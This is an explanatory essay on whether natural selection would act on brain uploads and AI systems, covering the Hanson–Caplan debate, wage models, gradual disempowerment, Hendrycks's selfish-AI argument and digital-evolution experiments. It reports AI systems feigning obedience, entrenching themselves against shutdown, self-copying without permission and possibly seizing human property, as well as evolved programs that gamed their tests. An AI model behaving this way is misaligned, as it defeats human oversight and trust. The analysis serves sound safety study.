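In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity or careful thought mostly use other incentives. He thinks the best comparison for uploads is the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. Hanson does not rule out slavery, but he reports in another post, *Caplan Debate Status*, that after reading the economic literature on it he still could not find a reason to expect all uploads to be slaves.

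Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, but this is only true if wages fall nearly to subsistence. An owner keeps the difference between what a slave's work is worth and what the slave costs to run. If free uploads earn 1% more than their running costs, an owner could take only about 1% of the value of their work. If they earn four times their running costs, an owner could take three quarters of it, which is a strong incentive to enslave them.

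According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan told Hanson that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if employers enslaved docile copies. The prediction about labour costs would still hold, because owners would also have to pay for hardware and energy. But the argument could no longer rely on the lawyer's consent, which was the main reason for thinking that the copies' lives would be worth living.

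Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepts most of Hanson's economics in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, but worries about what employers could do to uploads' minds. He describes how an employer could provide holidays while losing little work. It would keep one upload always on holiday and, each morning, make a thousand copies of it, work them for 24 hours and delete them. Every worker would remember a life of leisure, though 99.9% of the uploads would be at work. But he thinks employers would go further, giving uploads the equivalent of permanent stimulants and taking control of the reward centres in their brains, after which workers might never want to think about anything except their task.

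In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Breaks raise productivity, a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and people who look after their relationships at work often do better than those who only do their tasks. He adds that Alexander holds a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, so he is the sort of person employers would copy unaltered. This is a reasonable reply for early uploads, but the evidence comes from people with unedited brains, and Hanson offers no assurances about the long term.

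### A billion copies in a month

Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less. If it doubled daily, one upload would become about 1.07 billion in 30 days.

It would run out of computers long before then. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each brain needs 10¹⁹ operations a second, so that capacity could run 100 uploads, and daily doubling would pass that number on the seventh day. Restrepo's lower figures for the brain, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, would postpone the limit to day 17 at the latest. His figure for the world's capacity dates from 2023 and is now too low, but ten times as many computers would add only three or four days.

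After that, the population could grow only as fast as factories made chips and utilities supplied power. If each of an upload's 12,500 chips drew 700 watts, a billion uploads would use more than 400 times as much energy as humanity uses now. Someone would also have to lend the money, and employers would have to want the workers. Hanson points out that people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, so even a very fast upload could not learn everything from books. Governments might also limit copying.

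In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the whole economy to double every few weeks once minds can be uploaded. Today's economy can build machines quickly but takes decades to raise and train a worker, whereas an upload economy could manufacture workers as well as machines. He estimates that today's factories take one to three months to produce as much machinery as they contain. He also extrapolates from the enormous increases in growth rate that occurred when people took up farming and again when they industrialised.

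Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim" and expects planning rules and shortages of natural resources to prevent it. Hanson answers that people could have used similar arguments to rule out the earlier jumps in growth, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan seems right that the evidence is thin. There are only two past accelerations to extrapolate from, and the estimate for factories leaves out much of what factories need, such as mines and power stations. But wages could fall without monthly doubling if the number of copies grew faster than the demand for their work.

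In the very long run, physics would limit growth. Bostrom considers a civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light. After t years it has reached a sphere with volume proportional to t³, so it gains new resources at a rate proportional to t². This growth is polynomial, so a population growing by any steady percentage would eventually overtake it. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of the expansion, the sphere would become eight times larger, while a population growing at just 1% a year would become about 21,000 times larger. The average person would get poorer unless innovation kept making up the difference, and The Age of Em's *Introduction* argues that innovation must also slow down eventually in a bounded universe.

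Bostrom adds that a government could not solve the problem by guaranteeing every upload an income while allowing unlimited copying. Copying normally stops when a new copy could not earn enough to support itself, and the guarantee would remove that limit. Suppose the programme initially costs 0.1% of economic output, the economy doubles every year and the number of uploads doubles every month. After a year there would be 4,096 times as many uploads but only twice as much output, so the programme would cost about 205% of output. If hardware ran short, its rent would rise until the guaranteed income no longer covered it.

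### Would biological people get rich?

Biological people could not compete with such cheap workers for long, but they would start out owning almost everything. Hanson argues that most of them could gain more as owners than they lost as workers if they spread their savings across many kinds of asset and a large part of uploads' wages went to repaying loans. By his figures, if investments doubled every month along with the economy, $100,000 would become about $410 million in a year. Hanson still expects biological people's share of all wealth to fall.

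Someone with no savings would lose her wages and gain nothing. In 1994, Hanson proposed taxing uploads and their copies and paying the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Economists have since studied similar questions about AI systems that can do any job. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first, while computers make workers more productive, but could fall as fast as computer prices once computers do most jobs. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage ends up no higher than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in his model, but people's total wages end up no lower than before, because people could always set up a zone without such AI systems and produce what they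 used to. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labour income need not disappear as automation becomes complete, if technology or extra capital makes the remaining human work productive enough.

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down if the zone has to compete for other scarce resources. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from this possibility. He writes output as

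Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and W is land, which nobody can make more of. The wage is what one extra worker adds to output. Take a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 as an illustration. If AI systems multiply the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall by half, because everyone is still sharing the same land. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett expects it to do so for many years, but not forever. He guesses that there is a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

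Such wages would be worse than Malthusian for a biological person. In Malthus's theory, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starve and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. Digital workers don't eat, so wages could settle at the cost of running them, even if a person could not live on that. People would then need dividends, welfare or charity.

### Would they keep what they own?

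*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a possible future in which a slow human economy continues beside a fast-growing AI economy for as long as the AI systems respect human property. Hanson expected uploads to respect it because revolts are rare among people who live and work together. Short people, for example, could band together to kill all the tall people, but they have close friends who are tall, and they might be the next victims themselves. He therefore wanted uploads to use the same banks, courts and markets as everyone else. In 2016 he compared biological people to today's pensioners, whom workers support and don't rob.

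Caplan objects that uploads would live much faster than biological people. If each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and 100 generations passed in one calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, the chance would be 18%, because only about 40 generations of 25 years would pass in a year. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but the general point is sound, because a law that had lasted a thousand years for uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would be only a year old to everyone else.

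Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. After a public debate, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented on Econlib that he had meant at most 30%. Caplan is less worried than his calculation suggests. In his Econlib summary, he predicts that biological people would be safe if uploads were docile, but in great danger if uploads were like us.

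People might also lose control without any revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, whose votes and spending would have less influence. A state that raised nearly all its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens without losing much revenue, and the companies would have the money to influence its property laws.

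Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people get richer while their share of wealth and power shrinks, which is roughly what Hanson predicts. It becomes absolute when they can no longer secure what they need to live. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment because AI systems and people both need land and energy. Someone whose savings grew a hundredfold would still be worse off if land and food prices rose a thousandfold.

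*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these scenarios still seem to depend on misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their users don't share. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI adviser, people could see the danger coming and vote or invest accordingly. This would help people less if they no longer had votes or savings that counted, since an AI system loyal to a company or a government might help it act against them. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That progress might be interrupted, because chip factories and data centres depend on the same courts, power grids and financial markets that are supposed to be failing everyone else.

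## Under what conditions does natural selection act on digital minds?

In the example of the uploaded lawyers, copies of the few who accept low pay eventually fill the profession. No lawyer has to change her mind, because the willing ones leave more copies, and those copies are willing too. This is natural selection, which doesn't depend on genes or bodies.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss them in *The Selfish Machine?*, and in outline they are:

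1. Variation. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.
3. Differences in reproduction. Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.

The lawyers meet all three conditions. A thousand exact copies of one lawyer would not, because they have no differences for selection to act on. A thousand different lawyers would also fail to meet the conditions if a lottery decided whom to copy. Some would still become more common through luck, but biologists call that drift rather than selection.

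Traits can also spread by accident. If the lawyer whom employers copy most loves jazz, her copies will love it too, and jazz will become popular among lawyers without helping any of them win clients. In an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) adopts a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires the trait itself to help cause the difference in reproduction, which a love of jazz does not do. In animals that reproduce sexually, the shuffling of genes gradually separates useful traits from the ones that happened to accompany them. Copying a whole mind keeps them together, so many of the traits that spread among uploads could do so by accident.

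### The Price equation

George Price, an American working in London, published an equation in 1970 that puts the same ideas into mathematics:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

- z is the amount of some trait in one individual, such as the hours an upload works each week. z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is how much that average changes in one generation.
- w is the individual's fitness, measured here as the number of copies it contributes to the next generation, including itself if it survives. w̄ is the average fitness.
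- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated.
- Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average among its copies. E means the average over all the originals.

Suppose half of a population of uploads work 40 hours a week and leave one copy each, while the other half work 60 hours and leave three. The average working week is 50 hours and the average fitness is 2. The covariance between fitness (w) and hours worked (z) is the average of w·z minus the product of the two averages, which is (1×40 + 3×60)/2 − 2×50 = 10. Dividing by the average fitness gives 5 hours.

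If every copy works exactly as long as its original, Δz is zero and the average rises from 50 to 55 hours in one generation. If every copy works five hours less than its original, the equation's Δz term equals −5 and the average stays at 50, even though hard workers still leave three times as many copies. Imperfect inheritance can also slow selection without cancelling it. If copies kept only half of their original's difference from the average, the average would rise by 2.5 hours instead of 5.

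The equation describes changes in any population in which each new member comes from an earlier one, but it can't predict which uploads will leave the most copies. That depends on what employers want, what hardware costs and who is allowed to make copies.

### How long a small advantage takes

Selection can turn a tiny advantage into dominance if it has enough generations. Let p₀ be a type's share of the population at the start and pₙ its share after n generations. If the type leaves a fraction s more copies than its rivals in every generation, then

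pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = (1 + s)ⁿ · p₀/(1 − p₀)

A type that starts at one in a million with a 1% advantage per generation reaches half the population in about 1,390 generations (the solution to 1.01ⁿ = 999,999). That is about 35,000 years if a generation takes 25 years, and under four years if it takes a day.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | At 25 years each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
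| 0.1% | 13,820 | 346,000 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 145 days |
| 100% | 20 | 500 years | 20 days |

The change would be easy to miss at first. With a 1% advantage, the type would still make up only about one in a thousand after half of the 1,390 generations. A single new variant might also die out by chance before it spreads. In a simple textbook model, a lone variant with a 1% advantage survives only about 2% of the time. That risk would be smaller for digital minds, since someone could keep the file and run it again later.

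A shortage of computers would limit population growth but need not limit selection. Suppose a company's machines can run a fixed number of uploads. If each day it deleted 1% of the ordinary ones and none of a more productive type, then filled the gaps with copies of those that remained, the productive type would gain about 1% a day on the others although the population never grew. The speed of selection depends on how often owners replace one mind with a copy of another. If they did so once a year, a gain that takes 1,390 days with daily replacement would take 1,390 years.

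### Why selection on people is slow

Bostrom says modern humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. People evolved to want sex and to care for their children, and before contraception those desires were enough to produce plenty of offspring. Now many couples have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would evolve a stronger wish for children or perhaps an instinctive dislike of birth control.

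Boudry and Friederich argue that selection on humans has weakened because people have fewer children and far fewer children die. But selection can act through births as well as deaths, and some groups still have many more children than others. Bostrom cites research in which university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of education.

He also mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women had nine children each on average in the mid-twentieth century. A group with that birth rate that began as one person in a million would make up half of humanity in about nine generations, or 230 years, if every descendant stayed and had as many children while everyone else only replaced themselves. In reality, descendants can leave, have smaller families or marry outsiders.

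Copying would remove most of these obstacles, because a copy needs no childhood and keeps its original's values. Most of the first uploads would probably share our lack of interest in multiplying. But if even a few wanted thousands of copies and could pay for the hardware, their desire to multiply would spread in years rather than millennia.

### Where would new variation come from?

Copying errors supply much of the variation in living things. Boudry and Friederich report that in cells like ours, the error rate after proofreading and repair is at most about one per ten billion DNA letters copied. Computers can check a copy against the original and correct it, so copies of an upload could be exact. Even without correction, errors might matter little. If one bit in a trillion flipped, about 8,000 of the eight thousand trillion bits in a one-petabyte upload would be wrong, which probably wouldn't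 affect a brain model that tolerates ordinary neural noise.

Selection could still begin with the differences among the first people uploaded. Suppose employers start with equal numbers of copies of 1,000 people, and one person leaves 10% more copies per generation than each of the others. Her copies make up half the population after about 72 generations and 99.9% after 145, when selection has almost no variation to act on. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved a general version of this, that selection raises average fitness at a rate proportional to the heritable variation in fitness. Without a source of new differences, selection among uploads would act quickly and then stop.

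Learning is one source of heritable variation among uploads. An upload could pass on everything it had learned, which animals can't do through their genes. If a lawyer came to enjoy overtime and her employer then copied her, the new copies would enjoy it from their first day. But an emulation without long-term plasticity wouldn't change in this way, and an employer who restarted its workers from the same saved file every morning would discard whatever they had learned. The saved file would resemble the cells that become eggs and sperm, while the day's workers would resemble the rest of the body, whose changes aren't passed on to offspring.

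Editing could supply much larger differences, especially by the trial and error that Sotala describes. Bostrom adds that engineers might learn to isolate a mind's module for language or arithmetic and connect it to modules from other minds. If 1,000 people each supplied ten compatible modules, there would be 10³⁰ possible combinations. But modules may work well only with the ones they developed alongside. If so, almost none of the combinations would function. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it.

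AI systems have all these sources of variation and some others. Developers train new models, customers adapt them to particular jobs, and programmers copy useful code from one product to another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this copying to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria rather than through their own mutations. An AI system that writes software might even work out what it needs to survive and then look for the code.

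### Hendrycks's argument about AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions or soon will, and that selection will tend to make them selfish. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A parasite that steers an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat the ant, is selfish in this sense.

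He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals will want different agents for different jobs. In his view, inheritance requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones, not that the earlier ones reproduce. He gives the example of Microsoft replacing Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a rival's product. He also expects differences in reproduction, because people will keep, copy and imitate the systems that serve them best or seem to.

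Some harmful traits could also help a system spread. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. Similarly, an agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off.

Selection could favor entangled agents without anyone wanting it, though the process might be slow. For a rough calculation, suppose companies switch off 5% of the easily removed agents each month but only 3% of the entangled ones, and replace them with copies of those still running. If entangled agents start at 1% of the total, they will make up half after about 18 years. Developers currently replace their models far more often than that, and a new model could undo the trend unless its designers had copied the entanglement too.

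Hendrycks thinks some natural selection among AI systems is certain, and the open question is how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if the systems adapt quickly, differ widely and compete hard, and he thinks competition will also push people to hand over more decisions to them. This is a reasonable account of what makes selection strong. Whether strong selection would produce selfishness depends on who does the selecting and what they can see, and this part of his argument has drawn the most criticism.

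In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model. Cowen wants any such model to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few people want ruthless assistants. He also wants it to assume that people can use the contracts studied in principal–agent theory, in which one party rewards another for results that serve its interests. Such contracts might work perfectly if AI systems were indifferent to risk, and people might stop investing in AI systems that shirked completely.

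Harris's 2026 model of AI systems that design their own successors partly meets this demand, because it lets humans decide which systems receive computing power. But Cowen's assumptions don't settle the matter. Hendrycks had already pointed out that a system can spread by only appearing useful, such as by telling users what they want to hear. A contract has the same weakness if the person paying can't tell good results from ones that only look good.

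### Is AI development more like breeding?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this implies much. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet most dogs are gentle and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Processes vary along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals reproduce, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals with reliable inheritance and a steady supply of small mutations are clear examples of Darwinian populations. Empires are marginal examples because successful ones expand but don't produce new ones. Most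 computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

AI development differs from clear examples of natural selection in several ways. Ideas move freely between companies, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large changes at once and have some idea of what those changes will do. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

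A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI weapons to be lethal, as people have bred some dogs to fight. But the army wouldn't want weapons that ignored its orders, so the danger would come from traits it had chosen. Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition doesn't always make products less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate the industry.

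Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here, because people who must compete aren't free to choose what they would ideally want. A company may prefer a transparent agent but buy an opaque one because its rivals' opaque agents are cheaper. Boudry and Friederich seem right that the selector's wishes strongly affect which traits spread. But their airline example works partly because crashes can't be hidden, whereas an agent that quietly breaks the law for its owner may please both the owner and their customers for years.

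Deception raises a similar problem, because a system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would pretend for this reason only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the system's designers noticing and acting against it.

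Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and power-seeking if the systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also think it possible that intelligent systems would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would be a different process, but not necessarily a safer one for people.

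### Evolvable AI and major transitions

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announced that such systems may soon emerge. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. Boudry and Friederich similarly distinguish domesticated from feral systems.

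They are less reassured by domestication, however. Farmers mostly select animals and plants for traits such as milk yield or cob size, which have little effect on how easily people can control them. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over animals. The three also point out that many people now do the selecting. A company might train its model to be docile, but other people can modify a published model and keep the versions that attract the most attention or evade filters.

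Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of farmers and dog owners also made their own choices without a central plan, and produced great variety rather than one aggressive type. He adds that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas companies give AI agents money, passwords and the ability to write software. The point about farmers and dog owners is better, but it holds only if the people choosing have different preferences. If nearly everyone prefers the cheapest agent that gets the job done, their separate choices could all favor the same traits.

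In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding could go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. For example, if a system failed disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a billion real tasks would produce about a thousand. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

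Attempts to remove escaped systems could make matters worse. Imperfect controls on self-copying software could eliminate the easiest targets and leave resistant copies to multiply, as an imperfect treatment does with bacteria. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but no catastrophe. His comparison assumes that defenders have time to respond, which is less certain if the attacker is intelligent and can rewrite itself.

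Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could be a major evolutionary transition. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed the concept of major transitions in the 1990s to describe the few events that changed how evolution works, such as the origin of cells with nuclei, multicellular bodies and human language. Some changed how living things store and pass on information, and others also turned separate individuals into parts of a larger one, as when single cells became parts of an animal. AI systems that evolved on their own would be a new kind of evolving thing made of a new material, so their origin would fit the broader description of a transition as a change in how evolution works.

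*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that people and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them as a unit. An earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explores how this could begin if children received copies of their parents' AI devices. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and those with more helpful AI might have more children.

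Lewontin's conditions suggest that natural selection isn't yet acting on combinations of a person and an AI. Millions of unrelated people use the same few models and switch whenever a better one comes out, so these combinations don't differ much in lasting ways, and parents don't pass them on. Even if both conditions were met, selection would act over human generations of about 25 years, during which the AI could change beyond recognition. A family of uploads copied from one person is a more natural candidate for a larger individual, because its members start out identical, and the cells of a body are nearly identical too.

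### Uploads and AI systems compared

Most of the recent argument concerns AI systems, and its conclusions don't all carry over to uploads.

| | Uploads | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Differences among the people scanned, then learning and editing | New models, customised versions, memories, instructions and borrowed code |
| Inheritance | Almost perfect, including memories and values | Perfect for copies, looser between one model and the next |
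| Differences in reproduction | Depend on earnings, running costs and perhaps the upload's own wishes | Depend mainly on what developers and customers choose |
| Length of a generation | Long while hardware is expensive, perhaps days later | Short for copies, months or more between major models |
| Starting motives | Those of an evolved animal | Those that training produced |

Uploads meet the inheritance condition better than AI models trained from scratch. A company training a new model may keep the old model's data and methods but lose many of its smaller quirks, so a quirk that gave one model a slight advantage may not last long enough to spread. An upload's quirks would survive every copy unless someone edited them out.

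AI systems vary more than uploads would, and at present they are far easier to copy and edit. For a long time there might be too few uploads, and too little turnover among them, for selection to have much effect, especially if AI systems had already taken most of the jobs.

The last row of the table may matter most. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on AI systems having no selfish motives to begin with, but uploads would start with the fear of death, ambition and love of family that natural selection gave people. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle or pigs. Uploads would also understand an employer's attempt to breed them for docility, and might pretend to be docile. The reply that deception presupposes selfishness doesn't reassure in this case, because uploads would already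 have selfish motives.

Escaped AI systems, by contrast, might stay tame for a while. A reader of Boudry's 2026 post points out that feral dogs are still much friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. But if copies replaced one another daily, that period could be very short, as the table of generation times shows.

Uploads might also control their own reproduction from the start. A free upload who decided when to copy herself and paid for the hardware would never have been domesticated. If employers owned the uploads, they would make that decision instead, and selection would favour whatever made an upload profitable to them. Selection could be equally fast in both cases but favour different minds.

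### What makes selection stronger or weaker?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system can create new copies, pass on changes to its memory or code, and generate new variants. They also propose checking whether anything, such as a reward or a market, favours some variants over others, and whether the system can reach tools and computers outside its own program. The first four checks amount to Lewontin's conditions, and similar checks would work for uploads. The lists below leave out human control because it mainly affects the direction of selection, though a determined breeder can also change a population much faster than nature does.

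Selection on digital minds is stronger when:

- the minds differ widely in traits that affect how many copies they leave;
- copies keep those traits, including anything the original learned;
- the most successful kinds leave many more copies than the rest;
- owners delete and replace minds often, so that generations are short;
- hardware is scarce, so that one kind's gain is another's loss;
- the same traits stay useful for many generations.

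It is weaker when:

- nearly all the minds are identical copies of a few originals;
- owners keep restarting them from the same saved files;
- developers replace whole populations with new designs;
- useful traits pass freely between lineages, so that no lineage keeps its advantage for long;
- luck has more influence than ability on who gets copied;
- laws or customs allow every mind about the same number of copies.

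## What have experiments with evolving software shown?

Researchers have no uploads to experiment on, but they have been evolving much simpler software for more than thirty years. In most of these experiments, small programs copy themselves, random errors change some of the copies, and the programs compete for memory and processor time.

### Parasites in a computer's memory

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built one of the first such systems. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. He started it with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The programs took turns on the processor. When they filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray did not set a goal for the programs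 or score them.

Within a few million steps, programs appeared in Tierra that could not copy themselves. A Tierra program finds its parts by searching for marker patterns, and one flipped bit could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. Tierra let programs run one another's code but not overwrite it, so these short programs multiplied by running the copying routines of nearby programs. Ray called them parasites.

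Some programs of 79 instructions then proved resistant to the parasites. Hyper-parasites evolved later and drove the parasites extinct. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite took control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Some of the programs that followed could copy themselves only in groups, and cheats then invaded the groups. According to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the original.

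Ray planned none of this, but his design choices affected it. He could set how processor time depended on a program's length, and so make selection favour short programs, long ones or neither. He also designed a language in which random changes would often leave a working program, because in ordinary machine code they almost never do.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, made controlled experiments easier. In the profile *Digital Evolution*, Adami says he wanted experiments like those the biologist Richard Lenski runs on bacteria. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that programs in Avida can earn extra processor time by performing calculations, which lets them copy themselves faster.

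Lenski and his colleagues used Avida for *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). The hardest task, comparing two binary numbers bit by bit, takes nearly 20 instructions working together. When programs could also earn processor time for eight simpler tasks, 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability. Complex abilities evolved only when simpler ones were rewarded too, because programs could then build on what they already had.

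Parasites could also drive this kind of progress. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) stopped rewarding harder tasks more than easier ones and added parasites that took 80% of a host's processor time. A parasite could infect only hosts that performed a task it could perform itself. The hardest task evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Hosts escaped by switching tasks, usually to harder ones because the parasites could still infect earlier kinds of host. The researchers chose both the tasks and the rule for infection, so the result shows that parasites can make their hosts more complex but doesn't show that they usually do.

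### Getting what you measure

Engineers also use evolution as a design tool. They write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and breed from the candidates that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about unexpected results. In many of them, candidates scored well without doing what the engineer wanted.

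- Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would walk. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.
- Researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and checked whether its output was in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.
- Another team scored programs by comparing their output with the correct answers, which it kept in files. One program deleted the files, and then every program got a perfect score.

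Ofria's experience with Avida is more worrying. He wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. He had used the same inputs in every test, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. He then varied the inputs, but some programs performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck and spread. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting fast copiers as they ran.

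Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would pretend to be obedient only if it already had selfish motives. Ofria's programs had no motives, but they evolved to behave differently during the test because he deleted the ones that didn't. A misleading test result therefore doesn't require an intention to mislead. Ofria noticed the problem because he was already measuring copying speed in the main population. Someone who relied only on the test would have missed it.

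Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't measure how often such failures happen. They think a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they intend is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers. In several of the stories, the researchers noticed a flaw in the scoring and corrected it. Such flaws are easier to notice when the result is visibly wrong, as when a creature falls over.

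### Copying that nobody programmed

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and split it again. The running code could overwrite any part of either program. The researchers did not score the programs, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. This also happened when they turned off random mutation, so they concluded that self-copiers arose mainly through programs rewriting one another.

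Two of the same researchers have since helped to revise that explanation. The 2024 experiments could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can identify a single self-copier. In the original system, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average. When programs were generated completely at random, it took about 29 million, but only 450,000 if half the bytes were working instructions. Chance alone can therefore produce self-copiers at least as easily as the original system. They still need interaction to spread, because they multiply by overwriting other programs.

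Other researchers had found self-copiers by chance before. Koza found some by random search in the programming language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none arose even after billions of runs. The shortest self-copier they could write in it took 60 bytes. When they added one by hand, its copies often took over.

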